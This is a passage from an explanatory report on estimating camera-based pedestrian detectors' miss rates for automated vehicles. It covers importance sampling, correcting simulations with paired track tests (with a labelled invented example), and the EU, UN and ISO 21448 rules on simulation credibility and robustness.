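That precision can be misleading. The other 5,000 runs have a weight of almost 2 each, so a single miss among them would add 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, four times its original value. Even with no misses, those 5,000 runs are consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.06% in ordinary conditions, 12 times the estimate. Importance sampling therefore gives little protection against a danger the tester thought negligible, although it measures known dangers efficiently.

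Reweighting also fails if the tester never selects a condition in which failures occur, because weights apply only to cases in the sample. Any error in p, the real-world frequency of a condition, causes a proportional error in that condition's estimated contribution to the failure rate. If dense smoke is five times as common as assumed, its actual contribution is five times the estimate. The tester must also know q, the probability of selecting each case, which is usually impossible to work out for cases that a genetic algorithm picked.

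Few researchers have tried to estimate failure rates. In most of the 32 papers that Zhong and colleagues collected, researchers were trying to find more failures, more severe failures or just the first one. Among the exceptions, Nitsche and colleagues estimated collision rates for two automatic emergency brakes with ordinary random sampling, and Norden and colleagues used importance sampling to test openpilot in CARLA. According to the survey's classification, neither team varied the weather or lighting, so their rates reflect how the systems handle traffic but not how they handle poor visibility.

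### Correcting a simulation with real tests

A small number of real tests can correct the bias in a large simulation if each real test has a simulated copy. The tester measures how much the real and simulated results differ in these pairs, then adds the difference to the result of the large simulation:

corrected rate = simulated rate in the large set + (real rate in the pairs − simulated rate in the pairs)

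Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in 10,000 simulated encounters with condensation. The team repeats 200 of these encounters on a test track, with real moisture on the camera's window and a dummy as the pedestrian. These are invented results:

| | Missed on the track | Found on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in simulation | 22 | 2 |
| Found in simulation | 8 | 168 |

The detector missed the dummy in 30 of the real tests (15%) and in 24 of the simulated copies (12%). The difference is 3 percentage points, so the corrected miss rate is 13%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The 200 real tests alone would have given 15%, with a margin of about 5 points. Without a simulator, matching the corrected estimate's precision would take roughly 500 real tests.

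This works because the simulation and the track largely agree on which encounters are difficult. If they agreed only by chance, about 4 encounters would be misses in both, and 46 would be misses in just one. The correction would still be 3 points, but its margin of error would grow to almost 7 points, larger than the margin from the real tests alone.

The pairs must be a random sample of the large set, or the tester must at least know how they differ from it. Tian and colleagues' tests with a real vehicle can't provide a correction, because they repeated only cases that had failed in simulation. Selecting pairs this way would empty the bottom row of the table above, which includes the 8 misses that the simulation didn't predict.

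Applying a correction to another severity requires a further assumption about how the gap between simulated and real miss rates changes with severity. Suppose the simulated miss rate in very light condensation is 1%. Adding the 3-point difference from the pairs gives a real rate of 4%, while multiplying by the 1.25 ratio from the same pairs gives 1.25%. Tests with heavier condensation can't show which figure is right. Applying the correction to a retrained detector also requires an assumption, because the new version may respond differently to the simulator's defects.

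Paired tests are also little use for very rare failures. If the miss rate in clear weather is 0.1%, 200 real tests would produce an average of 0.2 misses, and the team would need 10,000 tests to expect ten. For clear weather, recordings from ordinary driving are a more practical source of real data than staged tests.

### What the EU asks of a simulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval for vehicles that drive themselves in a fixed area, along a fixed route or in a car park. Type approval is the official check that a vehicle model must pass before sale. The regulation gives "low sunlight glaring cameras" as an example of a critical scenario, so it covers impaired cameras.

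Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they can show that it is credible. The European Commission names five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. Among other things, the manufacturer has to:

- explain the simulation's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty;
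- justify why the remaining difference between simulated and real results is acceptable for the test;
- vary the model's parameters to find out which ones influence the results most;
- compare the simulation with reality using suitable measures, for which the regulation suggests detection rate, among others;
- state how much the results of random models vary, and be able to repeat any run exactly.

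For condensation, a manufacturer might find that droplet size matters most, compare detection rates behind real and simulated wet glass, and argue that a difference of 2 percentage points is small enough. The regulation doesn't set that tolerance. The assessment establishes the range of uses for which the simulation counts as credible, so a manufacturer that has checked its camera model only in light fog shouldn't use it to support claims about dense smoke.

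The approval authority can't rely on simulation alone. It has to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and testers may induce faults to see how the vehicle responds. Manufacturers must show that the perception system has "adequate robustness" against faulty sensor data and adverse conditions. Neither the performance requirements nor the rules for the physical tests define "adequate" with a maximum miss rate, a minimum visibility or a permitted number of lost pixels.

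Manufacturers also choose the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. They can exclude dense fog, so that in theory the vehicle's exposure to it is zero. But the vehicle then has to recognise fog and stop safely, so the safety of this choice depends on the runtime monitor that detects the fog. If the monitor misses a fifth of the encounters with fog, those encounters still count as exposure in the formula.

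Two numbers in the regulation come close to setting a limit for impaired cameras. One concerns road users who cut in ahead of the vehicle. For example, a vehicle closing in at 60 km/h must avoid a collision if the cut-in happens more than 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres, before the point where they would collide. The time is longer for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers. This requirement applies in all environmental conditions, but only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A cyclist hidden by smoke might not meet that condition.

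The other number is an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. It applies to the whole vehicle, and manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it. Converting it into a camera requirement takes several more assumptions. With 20 pedestrian encounters per hour and the example's miss rate of 0.30%, the detector would miss someone about once every 17 hours. To stay within the limit, no more than about 1 in 600,000 misses could end in a death. The detector would have to be much better than the one in the example, or other sensors would have to catch almost all of its mistakes.

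By the 3/n rule, showing directly that the death rate is within the limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. Ten thousand simulators running in real time could complete those hours in 125 days, but the result would still depend on how well they represent real roads.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March, mainly to prepare for unlimited numbers of automated valet parking systems. It didn't change the part on the credibility of simulations. For valet parking, it leaves the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority.

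### The UN rules and ISO 21448

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation for countries with a different approval system. Under these rules, virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

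*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a meeting report, explains that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring after sale. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin similarly described the draft global technical regulation as taking a "safety assurance" approach rather than relying on explicitly stated performance metrics. Neither document mentions a numerical limit for degraded cameras, and such a limit would fit poorly with this approach.

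Regulators are still working out the details of how to judge a simulation. A draft guidance document for the new rules was due for revision at a meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulators are also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that, at a workshop in May, they still had to agree on how to handle uncertainty, what safety margins to require and how to define levels of credibility. How far anyone can trust a simulated miss rate depends on the same three issues.

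ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, leaves the developer to choose and justify both an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and a validation target, such as a number of test hours without a certain kind of failure. The standard distinguishes between known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Simulation is well suited to the known ones, because engineers can program them. An unknown interaction between a worn lens coating and low sun won't appear in a simulator that models neither, so finding it requires real driving.

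Both the EU and the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use, so a company can check a predicted rate later. Suppose it collects 10,000 real pedestrian encounters and uses lidar data and human reviewers to find the misses. At the predicted rate of 0.30%, it should find about 30 misses, and normally between 19 and 41. If it found 60, the prediction was wrong. Only about 100 of these encounters would involve condensation, though, and at the predicted miss rate of 10% for those, anywhere from about 4 to 16 misses would be unsurprising. The company would need about 300 encounters with condensation, or 30,000 encounters in all, to reliably tell a real miss rate of 15% from the predicted 10%.
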